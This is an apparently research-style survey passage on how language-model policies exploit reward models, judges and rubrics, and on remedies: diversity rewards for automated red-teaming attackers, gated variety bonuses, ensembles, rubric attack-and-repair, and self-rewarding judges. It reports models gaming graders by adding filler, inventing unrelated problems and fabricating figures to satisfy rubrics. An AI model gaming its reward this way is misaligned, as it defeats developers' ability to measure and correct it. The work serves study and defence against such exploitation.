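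The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues describes two methods that examine the grader. Evaluator Stress Tests make controlled changes to a policy's answers during training and measure how the grader's score responds. The Cluster Separation Index flags answers whose internal representations in the reward model are far from those of ordinary answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues also warn against relying on KL divergence alone, because a policy can adopt a flattering tone without moving far from the reference model.

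### Choosing between warning signs

| Warning sign | What it needs | When it warns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-error audit | Test answers with a known ranking | Before training | Exploits unlike the test answers, and the size of the damage |
| Exploitation rate | A stronger panel to check every criterion | At regular tests during training | Errors the panel shares, and faults in the rubric |
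| Self-internalization gap | The rubrics and the policy's probabilities | Soon after quality peaks | Faults in the rubric |
| Log-reading agent | Saved answers and scores from many steps | After training, as tested | Subtle or overlapping exploits, and sometimes the real cause |
| Phrase search and regrading | A description of the exploit | Once someone has noticed the exploit | Any exploit not on the list |
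| Gradient fingerprints | Access to the model's parameters | Early in training | Some exploitation once nearly all answers have it |
| Comparison without a rubric | Capable judges or people | Whenever two versions exist to compare | Faults that the judges do not notice or mind |

Only the audit can prevent a bad run from starting, but it depends on someone thinking of the right test answers. An audit of the science verifier would have needed to include an answer that claims to satisfy the rubric without doing so. Developers could collect such answers from earlier runs, and the log-reading agent may be more useful for that than as an alarm.

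The exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap both use the rubric as the standard, so they would probably show no problem in a run that taught a model to write long, inaccurate answers. Comparing the trained and untrained models without the rubric can expose that problem, and it takes far less work than checking every criterion throughout training. People could compare a few hundred answers themselves, which would also avoid relying on model judges that may share the verifier's mistakes.

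## How can training reward variety without rewarding empty variation?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. In automated red teaming, one language model (the attacker) writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a classifier scores the answers for harm. Developers train the attacker with those scores as its reward. Repeating a successful prompt doesn't lower the reward, so the attacker tends to settle on one kind of prompt that works.

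Such a search can be a poor safety evaluation even when every failure it finds is real. Suppose the target has twenty separate weaknesses, and 950 of the attacker's 1,000 prompts succeed through the same one. The 95% success rate measures how reliably the attacker can exploit that weakness, but gives no information about the other nineteen. If the developers train the target to refuse prompts of that kind, the success rate may fall to almost zero and the target will look fixed. A search that succeeded only 5% of the time but found all twenty weaknesses would be much more useful.

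Training can also reward the attacker for variety, but this requires a measure of variety, which the attacker can exploit just as it can exploit the classifier.

### Multiplying success by variety

An influential early design came from OpenAI in December 2024. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model produce thousands of specific goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether the target's answer met it. The attacker received a goal and an example prompt, made several attempts in a row, and earned for each attempt

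$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{similarity}}\times R_{\text{diversity}}\times R_{\text{length}}.$$

The similarity term compares the first attempt with the example prompt, which keeps the attacker near the assigned goal. From the second attempt on, the diversity term replaces it. To compute this term, the researchers remove the part of the embeddings that represents the topic, which should leave mostly style and tactics. The term is then 1 minus the similarity between the new attempt and the most similar earlier one.

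Multiplying the success and diversity terms, instead of adding them, prevents the attacker from neglecting either. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as two scores of 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

The researchers added the length term after finding that the attacker could easily raise the diversity term by adding arbitrary text. The same prompt with different filler gets a different embedding. The length term reduces the reward for long prompts, but only by up to half, because rewards close to zero hurt training. Filler can still increase the reward under this formula. If it triples the diversity term from 0.1 to 0.3 and triggers the full length penalty, the reward for an attempt with a success score of 0.9 rises from 0.09 to 0.135.

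The main experiment on unsafe answers targeted GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's moderation classifier judged success. The first two columns of numbers below are average embedding distances between prompts.

| Attacker | Diversity | Diversity of style | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained on the classifier's score and a length penalty | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
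| Trained with goals and similarity, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Trained with the full reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The full reward recovered much of the lost variety for a moderate loss of success, but the attacks mostly failed to meet their assigned goals. Attackers trained to make several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time on the goal-specific questions, and the one-attempt version succeeded 15% of the time. This is probably because the success term averages the moderation score and the goal-specific score, so an attacker that satisfies only the moderation classifier still gets half the credit. The researchers averaged only these two scores, and multiplied everything else to stop the attacker from neglecting any term.

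Beutel and colleagues also compared their method with an older one that gives a bonus for novelty. The older method's prompts scored as fairly diverse on the embedding measure but looked much the same to a human reader. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may succeed by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target. The moderation classifier supplied part of the reward and also judged which attacks succeeded, so the 79% includes any such cases.

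### Sampling in proportion to the reward

A different approach drops the aim of maximising the reward. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, train the attacker to write each prompt $y$ with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{R(y)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}R(y).$$

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are trained to produce prompts in proportion to their scores. A prompt that scores 0.9 should appear three times as often as one that scores 0.3, and two prompts with equal scores should appear equally often.

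The difficulty is $Z$, a sum over every possible prompt. Earlier GFlowNets estimated it during training, which made them unstable. Kwon and colleagues avoid it by comparing prompts in pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(y_1,y_2)=\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}-\log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right]^2.$$

If the attacker writes one prompt nine times as often as another that scores a third as much, the loss is $(\log 9-\log 3)^2\approx1.2$, and training pushes the ratio of their frequencies from 9 towards 3. With $f(y)=\log\pi(y)-\log R(y)$, the average loss over independent pairs is twice the variance of $f$. It reaches zero only when $f$ is the same for every prompt, which makes $\pi$ proportional to $R$, as intended.

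Proportional sampling can produce mostly gibberish if the classifier gives gibberish even a small score. Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers may assign it 0.2 or 0.3. Suppose 100 prompts cause real failures and score 0.9 each, while 10,000 gibberish prompts score 0.25 each. The total reward is 90 for the real failures and 2,500 for the gibberish, so an attacker that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would write gibberish more than 96% of the time. With no safeguard, neither the old nor the new GFlowNet found any successful attacks.

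Their main safeguard is a fluency filter. For each prompt, it averages the log-probabilities that a reference model assigns to the seven least likely tokens, and sets the reward to zero if the average is too low. A cut-off of about −10 worked best, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in 22,000 for those tokens. Because the filter uses only the least likely tokens, it doesn't penalise long prompts for their length.

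The other safeguard deals with random variation in the scores, since the target may answer the same prompt differently each time. Training ignores any pair whose rewards differ by a factor of less than about 1.65. For example, it ignores a pair of prompts that score 0.8 and 0.9, but it can still compare each with a prompt that scores 0.3. As long as the remaining comparisons link all the prompts, ignoring the close pairs doesn't change the best policy.

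The researchers attacked a small Qwen model, using Llama Guard 3 both to supply the rewards and to judge success. To count distinct successful prompts, they grouped the prompts by embedding similarity.

| Method | Success | Distinct successes in 1,024 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, which maximises the reward | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 37% | 4 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7% | 75 |
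| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, found only three kinds of prompt, but its success rate would not reveal this. Jailbreak-R1 is not directly comparable because it is a larger model and the researchers did not retrain it for this target.

The count of distinct successes rises with the success rate as well as with variety. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 successes, nearly all distinct, while Stable-GFlowNet had about 950, or seven for each distinct kind. Jailbreak-R1's prompts were more varied by average embedding distance, at 0.80 against 0.48. The count is probably the better measure for finding weaknesses, because repeats do little harm. But the count also depends on how successes are grouped. Across three grouping methods, Stable-GFlowNet's count ranged from 81 to 107, while Jailbreak-R1's fell from 78 to 8 under a method that looks for dense clusters.

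Most of the gain seems to come from the fluency filter. The attacker found 20 distinct successes with the pairwise loss and the older safeguard, which multiplies the reward by the prompt's probability under a reference model. The filter raised this to 108, and ignoring close pairs raised it to 121. The last increase could be due to chance, since the main result varied by about 13 between runs.

A test that does not rely on counting clusters supports the claim that Stable-GFlowNet finds a broader range of attacks. Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse one method's prompts and then attacked it with another's. Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 23% of the time against a target trained on the earlier GFlowNet's prompts, while the earlier method succeeded 0.03% of the time in the reverse test.

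All of these figures still depend on the classifier. Schwinn and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, among other graders, was little better than chance at judging doubtful answers to hostile prompts. An attacker that samples in proportion to the classifier's score will cover the classifier's false alarms as thoroughly as the target's real failures, so the 134 distinct successes could include many false alarms. The only way to find out how many is to have people label a sample from each group.

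### Adding a bonus for variety

For ordinary questions, developers want several good answers instead of several failures, but the reward has the same problem. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, sample $k$ answers to each prompt and add a bonus for the whole group:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}r(x,y_i)+\alpha\log\det L(y_1,\dots,y_k)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

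Each entry of the matrix $L$ is the dot product of two answers' embeddings, and the determinant of $L$ is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. If two embeddings point in the same direction, the shape is flat and its volume is zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so in practice the researchers add the identity matrix $I$ to $L$ before computing the determinant.

They chose the determinant because average distance has a loophole. Take four answers whose embeddings have length 1:

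| Group of four answers | Average cosine distance | $\det(L+I)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 0 | 5 |
| Two copies each of two opposite answers | 1.33 | 5 |
| Four answers at right angles | 1.00 | 16 |

Average distance scores the two opposite answers above four different ones, while the determinant scores them no higher than four copies. Real embeddings rarely point in opposite directions, so the loophole is usually less extreme. Chen and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a model to recommend a city. After ordinary training, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times out of 100. With a bonus for average distance, 85 of the 100 recommendations were New Orleans or Asheville. With a bonus based on the determinant, the model recommended eleven cities, but three of them made up 86 of the recommendations.

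Adding the bonus to the same reward brought modest gains on broader tasks. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, the average score rose from 5.65 without the bonus to 5.92 with it, and the best of ten answers rose from 8.39 to 8.74, as scored by the reward model used in training. On school mathematics problems, accuracy on a single try was about the same (76.3% against 76.8%), but the chance that at least one of ten tries was correct rose from 87.9% to 91.2%. The mathematics result is stronger evidence of useful variety, because adding filler to a wrong answer does not correct it.

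The model learned to use filler when the reward checked only the final answer. It solved the problem correctly to earn the reward, then added an unrelated mathematics problem to make its response differ from the others. When the researchers multiplied the bonus for differing by the similarity between the response and the prompt, the model invented an extra problem on a related theme. For example, after calculating the total hours of Bobby's lunches and breaks, it calculated how many minutes he spent walking his dog.

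Chen and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model that scores the whole response, so that irrelevant additions lower the quality score. But quality still fell when they made the bonus more sensitive to near-copies by adding only a tenth of the identity matrix. The share of distinct four-word sequences on Dolly rose from 69% to 96%, while average quality fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

### Requiring quality before paying for variety

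A bonus that is simply added can compensate for a bad answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead pays it only to answers that pass a quality gate. The method gives one model six numbered roles ("You are role 1", and so on), collects an answer from each, and rewards answer $i$ with

$$r_i=\lambda_q\,r_{\text{qual}}(y_i)+\lambda_d\,g(y_i)\,d(y_i)+\text{penalties}.$$

Here $d$ is half the cosine distance to the nearest of the other five answers, and the gate $g$ is 1 if the reward model's score $s_i$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold is set separately for each prompt from the scores of five answers by the original model:

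$$\tau=s_{\min}+\alpha\,(s_{\max}-\bar s),\qquad r_{\text{qual}}=\mu\tanh\left(\frac{s_i-\tau}{\sigma}\right).$$

The tanh function limits the quality reward, so an excellent answer gets only slightly more reward than a good one. Penalties apply to excessive length, switching languages and formatting tricks.

Suppose the prompt asks for a metaphor about time, and the original model's five answers score 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. With $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is $1.0+0.5\times(3.0-2.0)=1.5$. Let $\mu=\sigma=\lambda_q=1$ and $\lambda_d=10$, and suppose one of the new answers is a lasagne recipe.

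| Answer | Reward-model score | Distance $d$ | Reward without gate | Reward with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 2.5 | 0.05 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Glacier | 2.3 | 0.15 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Lasagne recipe | −1.0 | 0.45 | 3.51 | −0.99 |

Without the gate, the recipe scores highest because nothing else in the group resembles it. The gate removes its credit for being different, so the glacier scores highest instead.

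The paper's comparison shows the same failure in training. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B with different rewards and gave them seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following with the numbered roles in use. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

| Reward | Accuracy with roles | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
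| No training, roles only | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Ungated bonus, weight 1 | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Ungated bonus, weight 10 | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Gated bonus | 71.6% | 0.257 |

A diversity of 0.976 means an average similarity of 0.024. Jiang and colleagues found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to entirely unrelated prompts, so the model trained with the ungated bonus can hardly have been answering the question. (The embedding models may differ, which makes this a rough comparison.)

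The gated method also did well against earlier methods. After longer training, its diversity on open-ended prompts was 0.482, compared with 0.132 for the original model and 0.274 for DivPO, which trains on pairs in which the preferred answer is both good and rare. Its average accuracy without roles was 73.2%, compared with 62.9% for the original model and 66.2% for DivPO. Most of the accuracy gain came from two multiple-choice tests, and the gain nearly vanished when the models could reason at length before answering (76.8% against 75.8%). When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, while the original gave about 18.

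### What gets past the gate

The gate checks only whether an answer is good enough. With the paper's diversity weight of 100, the glacier answer in the worked example gets a reward of about 15.7. A dull metaphor that scores 1.6, barely above the threshold, but has a distance of 0.20 gets about 20.1. So once answers pass the gate, training mostly rewards them for being unusual.

One of the paper's examples suggests what empty variation can look like. The prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model gave six different titles, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These four presumably counted as different books when compared by their embeddings, but the model may have found a pattern for generating titles.

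The gate is also a learned grader with its own errors. Its reward model belongs to the Skywork family, as does the one that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found to favour invented detail. A gate with that preference could let through six different fabrications and reward each one for being different. The gate's reward model also favours long answers, and GLM-4-9B learned during training to begin with needless preambles. Its quality score on NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers to open-ended prompts, fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Deleting the preambles raised the score only to 3.3, so they accounted for only part of the drop.

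The largest diversity figure in *Forty Shades of Blue*, 0.909 on open-ended prompts, warrants similar caution. The Qwen model reached it when it could reason before answering, and it again implies that the answers were less alike than answers to unrelated questions. The 76.8% quality figure beside it is accuracy on the standard tests without roles, so it doesn't measure the quality of those answers. On NoveltyBench, which scored quality and diversity on the same answers, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

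### Checking variety with a different measure

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, made it harder for training to flatter its own results by evaluating with a different embedding model and a different judge. One of the methods they tested multiplies an answer's average distance from the rest of its group by a soft gate:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-T)/\tau}}\times\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

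Here $s_i$ is the reward model's score, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $\tau$ now controls how sharp the gate is. With the paper's settings of $T=-5$ and $\tau=1$, an answer that scores −5 gets half the credit for distance, and one that scores −2 gets 95%.

This worked reasonably well. Out of 64 answers per prompt, the number of distinct kinds rose from 18 to 37, while quality fell from 90.5 to 87.5 on a 100-point scale. Adding a reward for moving away from the original model's answers further raised the average distance within the group, the measure that training rewarded, from 26 to 34 (also out of 100). But the number of distinct kinds, which was counted separately, fell to 33, and quality fell to 77.

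When Albalak and colleagues increased the group from 8 to 64 answers per prompt, quality fell to 69 and the number of distinct kinds of answer fell to 24.5, both the lowest values in the series. Distance from the original answers rose from 25.6 to 33.5, but distance within the group fell, so the model had moved away from its old answers and begun to converge on new ones.

Their alternative leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short hint for each attempt. The hints produced 22.8 answers out of 64 that were good, different from the original model's and distinct from each other. Direct training produced 7.6 such answers with the soft gate and 16.4 with DARLING, which uses a learned classifier to decide whether two answers are equivalent. The hint-writing model still learns from a reward model, a prompted judge and embedding distances, so its reward can be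 exploited too. But the answering model does not change, so it cannot learn to add filler, and the hint-writing model can make it add filler only through hints that people can read.

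## Does repairing, combining or updating graders prevent exploitation?

Rewarding variety does not correct a grader that mistakes bad answers for good ones. Developers can retrain the grader on its mistakes, combine it with other graders, write better criteria for it, or update it as the model it grades changes. Each method has helped in some tests, but none has reliably stopped exploitation.

### Retraining a reward model on its own mistakes

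*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that uses a reward model to find answers it scores wrongly and then retrains the model on them.

1. Train a policy on the preference data, so that it writes the kind of answer people preferred. At each step, take its five most likely next tokens and choose the one that minimises $r-\alpha\log\pi$, where $r$ is the reward for the answer so far and $\pi$ is the token's probability. The second term keeps the text readable. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens if $\alpha$ is positive.) The result should be a good answer with a low score.
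2. Train a second policy on the same data with the preferences reversed, and choose tokens that raise the reward. This should give bad answers with high scores.
3. Keep a new good answer only if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad answer only if it scores above the original good one.
4. Add the surviving answers to the data with the correct labels, and train the reward model again from scratch.

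In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The search produced a rambling, misspelt refusal that scored −3.56, while an answer that suggested cat litter and crushed vitamins, with a possible allergic reaction, scored 0.73. Retraining teaches the reward model to score the refusal higher than the harmful answer.

Pathmanathan and Huang tried this on two datasets about harmful requests, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data (42,537 pairs) and BeaverTails (75,077 pairs), and generated new answers for only 5% of the pairs. To test the retrained reward model, they had another model alter the preferred answers with padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. On both datasets, the alterations misled the retrained model less often on average, although capital letters misled it slightly more often. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the first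 dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the second. Each test set had 512 pairs, so those falls amount to three and nine pairs.

When the researchers fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy dropped to 51.5%, close to guessing. The new pairs apparently help only when the model is also trained on the original data.

Step 3 also checks only the scores, not whether an answer labeled good is good, so a failed generation could enter the data with the wrong label. Some original labels look doubtful too. For a question about secretly stealing personal data, the "preferred" answer recommends phishing and malware, so the corrected pair trains the reward model to rank one harmful answer above another. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the generated answers.

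The benefits for policy training were small. The researchers used the repaired reward model for best-of-16 sampling, for reinforcement learning and to label pairs for direct preference training. In all three, Gemini rated the outputs slightly less harmful than those from the original reward model and about as readable. Diversity changed little, and not always in the same direction. But best-of-16 applies weak optimisation pressure, and the reinforcement learning stopped early. Pathmanathan and Huang also note that a KL penalty keeps policies away from the odd text that REFORM generates. The experiments therefore suggest that the repair does no harm in ordinary use, but they don't show whether it delays or prevents overoptimisation.

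### Averaging several graders

Reward models are combined because those trained on the same comparisons make partly different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained several reward models from different random starting points. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean, nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-N and reduced it in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues soon found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, because all the reward models sometimes made the same mistake.

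A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose again that true quality and each grader's error follow bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two graders. The average of $k$ graders then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Adding graders shrinks only the second term. The table gives the average true quality of the winner in best-of-100 sampling, which would be $2.51\sigma$ with a perfect grader.

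| Graders averaged | Independent errors ($\rho=0$) | Half-shared errors ($\rho=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.77\sigma$ | $1.77\sigma$ |
| 5 | $2.29\sigma$ | $1.98\sigma$ |
| 50 | $2.48\sigma$ | $2.04\sigma$ |

When half of the graders' error is shared, increasing their number from 5 to 50 barely helps. That much correlation is plausible, since Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes and the safety graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often made the same mistakes.

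Taking the minimum of the graders' scores works better than taking the mean when only one grader overrates a bad answer. If five graders all give a good answer 0.7, and a bad answer gets 0.6 from four of them and 2.0 from the fifth, the bad answer wins on the mean (0.88 to 0.7) but loses on the minimum (0.6 to 0.7). If all five overrate the bad answer at 0.9, it wins under both rules.

Taking the minimum of the graders' scores can also narrow the range of accepted answers, because one low score is enough to reject an answer. If each of five graders independently gives a good but unusual answer a low score 10% of the time, the answer will be rejected 41% of the time.

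Graders of different kinds might share fewer errors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model with both automatic tests and a model-based judge. A program that passes the tests gets zero reward if the judge finds that it exploited them. The tests can catch broken code that looks convincing, while the judge can catch code written only to pass the tests. The developers also ran the tests in a separate environment and removed project history that might reveal the solution, which closes some loopholes without a learned grader. The report describes all these measures as one system, so it does not show how much the judge contributed.

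### Rubrics for questions with no honest answer

If a rubric rewards the wrong thing, a better verifier will only apply it more faithfully. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) test this with questions that ask for a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of prevention, so the honest response is that nobody can calculate it from them. But a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. An answer giving 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

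In the main test, a language model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence, without any hint that the question is impossible. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score highly. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scores this answer and a prepared honest one. Opus 5 checks the attacker's answer against a certificate, which lists the claims the evidence permits and forbids. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

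The researchers tested eleven rubric-writing models on 150 questions and on 45 hard ones. They also tried adding an instruction to reward faithful use of evidence and penalise overclaiming. The table shows some of the exploit rates.

| Source of the rubric | 150 questions | 45 hard questions | Hard questions, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% | 36% |
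| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 82% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% | not tested |
| One generic rubric rewarding decisive answers | not tested | 64% | not tested |
| The certificate, turned into a rubric | not tested | 0% | not tested |

The rates in the last two columns are high partly because the hard questions were chosen as those on which at least two of three reference models had already written exploitable rubrics. The added instruction lowered all three rates, but only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it would not remain significant after correcting for testing three models.

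Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that the attacker exploited at least as often as the generic rubric. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can give an attacker a list of claims to make. For example, if a criterion asks for "the percentage", the attacker can make one up.

The 0% for certificate-based rubrics suggests that good criteria can make these questions safe to grade, but the result is partly circular, because the same certificate supplies the rubric and defines a violation. The other rates depend on which model checks for violations. With Opus 5's rubrics, a different attacker's answers and all the scores held fixed, the exploit rate was 33% when Opus 5 was the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Combining these checkers does not settle how often exploitation occurred. The other two flagged every answer that Opus 5 flagged, so requiring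 a unanimous verdict would give 33%, while counting every answer that any checker flagged would give at least 76%.

Rubrics did better when no one was trying to exploit them. For 18 of the hard questions, Qin and colleagues had a model write five ordinary answers without seeing the rubric. On the 13 questions where at least one answer was honest, the top-scoring answer was honest. The other five questions had no honest answer to select. An imperfect rubric may therefore be adequate for choosing among a few ordinary answers but fail when someone writes answers to beat it. Training is somewhere between these two cases, since the policy does not read the rubric but learns from many thousands of scores.

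### Attacking a rubric before training starts

Developers can run such an attack themselves and repair the rubric before a policy finds the same loophole. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between attack and repair for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A separate judge confirms that the mistake is serious, and a repair model adds a criterion to catch it.

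On nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences, the repaired rubrics ranked 77.1% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was 72.8% when answers were generated without trying to exploit the rubric, so deliberate attacks seem to help. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

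Yang and colleagues accept a repair to a rubric once the attacking answer scores less than full marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. On a rubric with ten equal criteria, the attacking answer could fail one, score 90%, and still beat an honest answer that missed two.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test by comparing the attack with an honest answer. Its method, RRI, works on medical tasks and rubrics invented by a language model. An adversary reads the rubric and tries to write a worthless answer that still earns a high score. For comparison, the same model also attempts the task honestly, with no access to the rubric. The rubric passes if the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher than the adversarial one.

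If the rubric fails, a repair model proposes new criteria and rewrites the task. The method keeps a rewrite only if a fresh attack has a smaller lead than before. After at most two rounds, the task enters training whether or not its rubric has passed. Almost 99% of the original rubrics failed the first test. In the main run, the method rewrote 2,796 of them:

| Result of a fresh attack | Before repair | After repair |
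|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the useless answer | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Honest answer ahead | 0.1% | 33% |
| Honest answer ahead by at least 0.20 | 0% | 22% |

Of the repaired rubrics, 78% still failed the researchers' own test. The post-repair figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the method used the same attack to select each rewrite and to measure its effect, and some attacks will have been weak by chance. When the researchers repaired rubrics again during training, the adversary found a new exploit after the first repair in 247 of 293 cases.

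Another language model also summarises the confirmed exploits in a memo of drafting rules for the model that writes later rubrics. The memo went through seventeen versions in the main run. The final version includes rules to avoid verbs like "mentions" and "addresses" and to require specific claims that can be true or false. One repaired rubric, about a patient with an irregular heartbeat, penalised a miscalculated stroke risk and an unjustified dose reduction. The policy's average reward on that task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

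On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians, a 9-billion-parameter policy scored 0.424 after training on tasks and rubrics from fixed instructions. Revising the instructions during training, without an adversary, raised the score to 0.506, and adding the adversary raised it to 0.533. Most of the gain therefore came from revising the instructions. The increase from the adversary is small enough that it could be variation between runs, since each score comes from a single run.

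The repairs may also be slightly mismatched to the exploits. Across all their runs, Dai and colleagues found that the most common exploits contained false or unsafe claims that no criterion penalised. Yet 81% of the criteria added during training in the main run rewarded an answer for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubrics weighted heavily towards inclusion produced longer answers with more false claims, so repairs of this kind could prevent one exploit but encourage more false claims.

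A remedy can also appear to reduce exploitation only because the policy learns more slowly. To check for this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 training steps, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks the training reward and the number of criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger judge rejects. If the reward and this number fall together, the policy may only be learning less.

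### When the judge changes with the policy

REFORM and RRI change the grader deliberately. In self-rewarding training, the grader changes as a side effect, because the same model writes and judges the answers. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to distinguish damage caused by the judge's existing errors from damage that occurs when the judge and the policy change together.

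The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give safe answers. In each round, the model wrote five answers per question, judged them and trained on the resulting preferences. GPT-5 measured the true quality of the answers and how often the model's verdicts were right. In the first round only, the researchers reversed some of the correct verdicts. They then continued training from the same point in two branches, with the current model judging each new round of answers in one and a frozen copy of the original model judging them in the other. The table gives changes in the percentage of good answers, with the first-round figures calculated by subtraction.

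| Correct verdicts in round 1 | Change in round 1 | Rounds 2–3, changing judge | Rounds 2–3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | 0 to −0.1 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | 0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1%, training on the bad verdicts directly lowered performance by half a point. Nearly all the later damage came from letting the judge change. When most of the verdicts were wrong, the model got much worse with either a frozen or a changing judge, so freezing the judge does not protect a policy from very bad labels.

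The two roles interfere because they share parameters. If $g_A$ is the gradient used to train the answers and $g_J$ is the gradient of the judge's own error, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the judge's error by about

$$-\eta\,\langle g_J,\,g_A\rangle.$$

Each step of learning to answer also improves the judge when the two gradients point in similar directions, but makes it worse when they point in opposite directions. The worsened judge then supplies the labels for the next round. This argument covers a single step, and Zhu and colleagues leave a proof of collapse over many rounds to future work.

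They also tested a compromise. Before each round, this method finds the directions in which parameter changes would most affect the judge's verdicts on 16 sample answers. It then halves the part of every update that lies in those directions. They compared it with the other two options on ordinary training questions and on questions selected because the judge was unreliable on them. Before training, the model gave good answers 89.9% of the time.

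| Judge | Ordinary questions, after three rounds | Misleading questions, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Changes freely | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Partly protected | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Frozen | 91.5% | 87.7% |

Freezing the judge gave the best protection here and lowered the score by 0.7 points in ordinary training. But with Qwen 2.5 7B, the partly protected judge did better on misleading questions, scoring 81.7% against 79.4% for the frozen one. A changing judge can also fail without any tampering. In ordinary training, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, fell from 88.6% to 45.4% good answers.

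Most of these runs lasted three rounds, which is too short to show what a policy would eventually learn about a frozen judge. In longer runs against fixed graders, such as those of Gao and colleagues, true quality often peaked and then declined. Zhu and colleagues show that freezing the judge prevents bad answers from corrupting it, but a policy can still learn to exploit the errors the judge started with.

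### The case for and against freezing

The main argument for freezing a grader is that scores stay comparable. After RRI repaired its rubrics, the 9-billion-parameter policy's average reward on the same tasks fell from 0.71 to 0.55. The rubrics had become stricter, but someone who saw only the two numbers might conclude that the policy had become worse.

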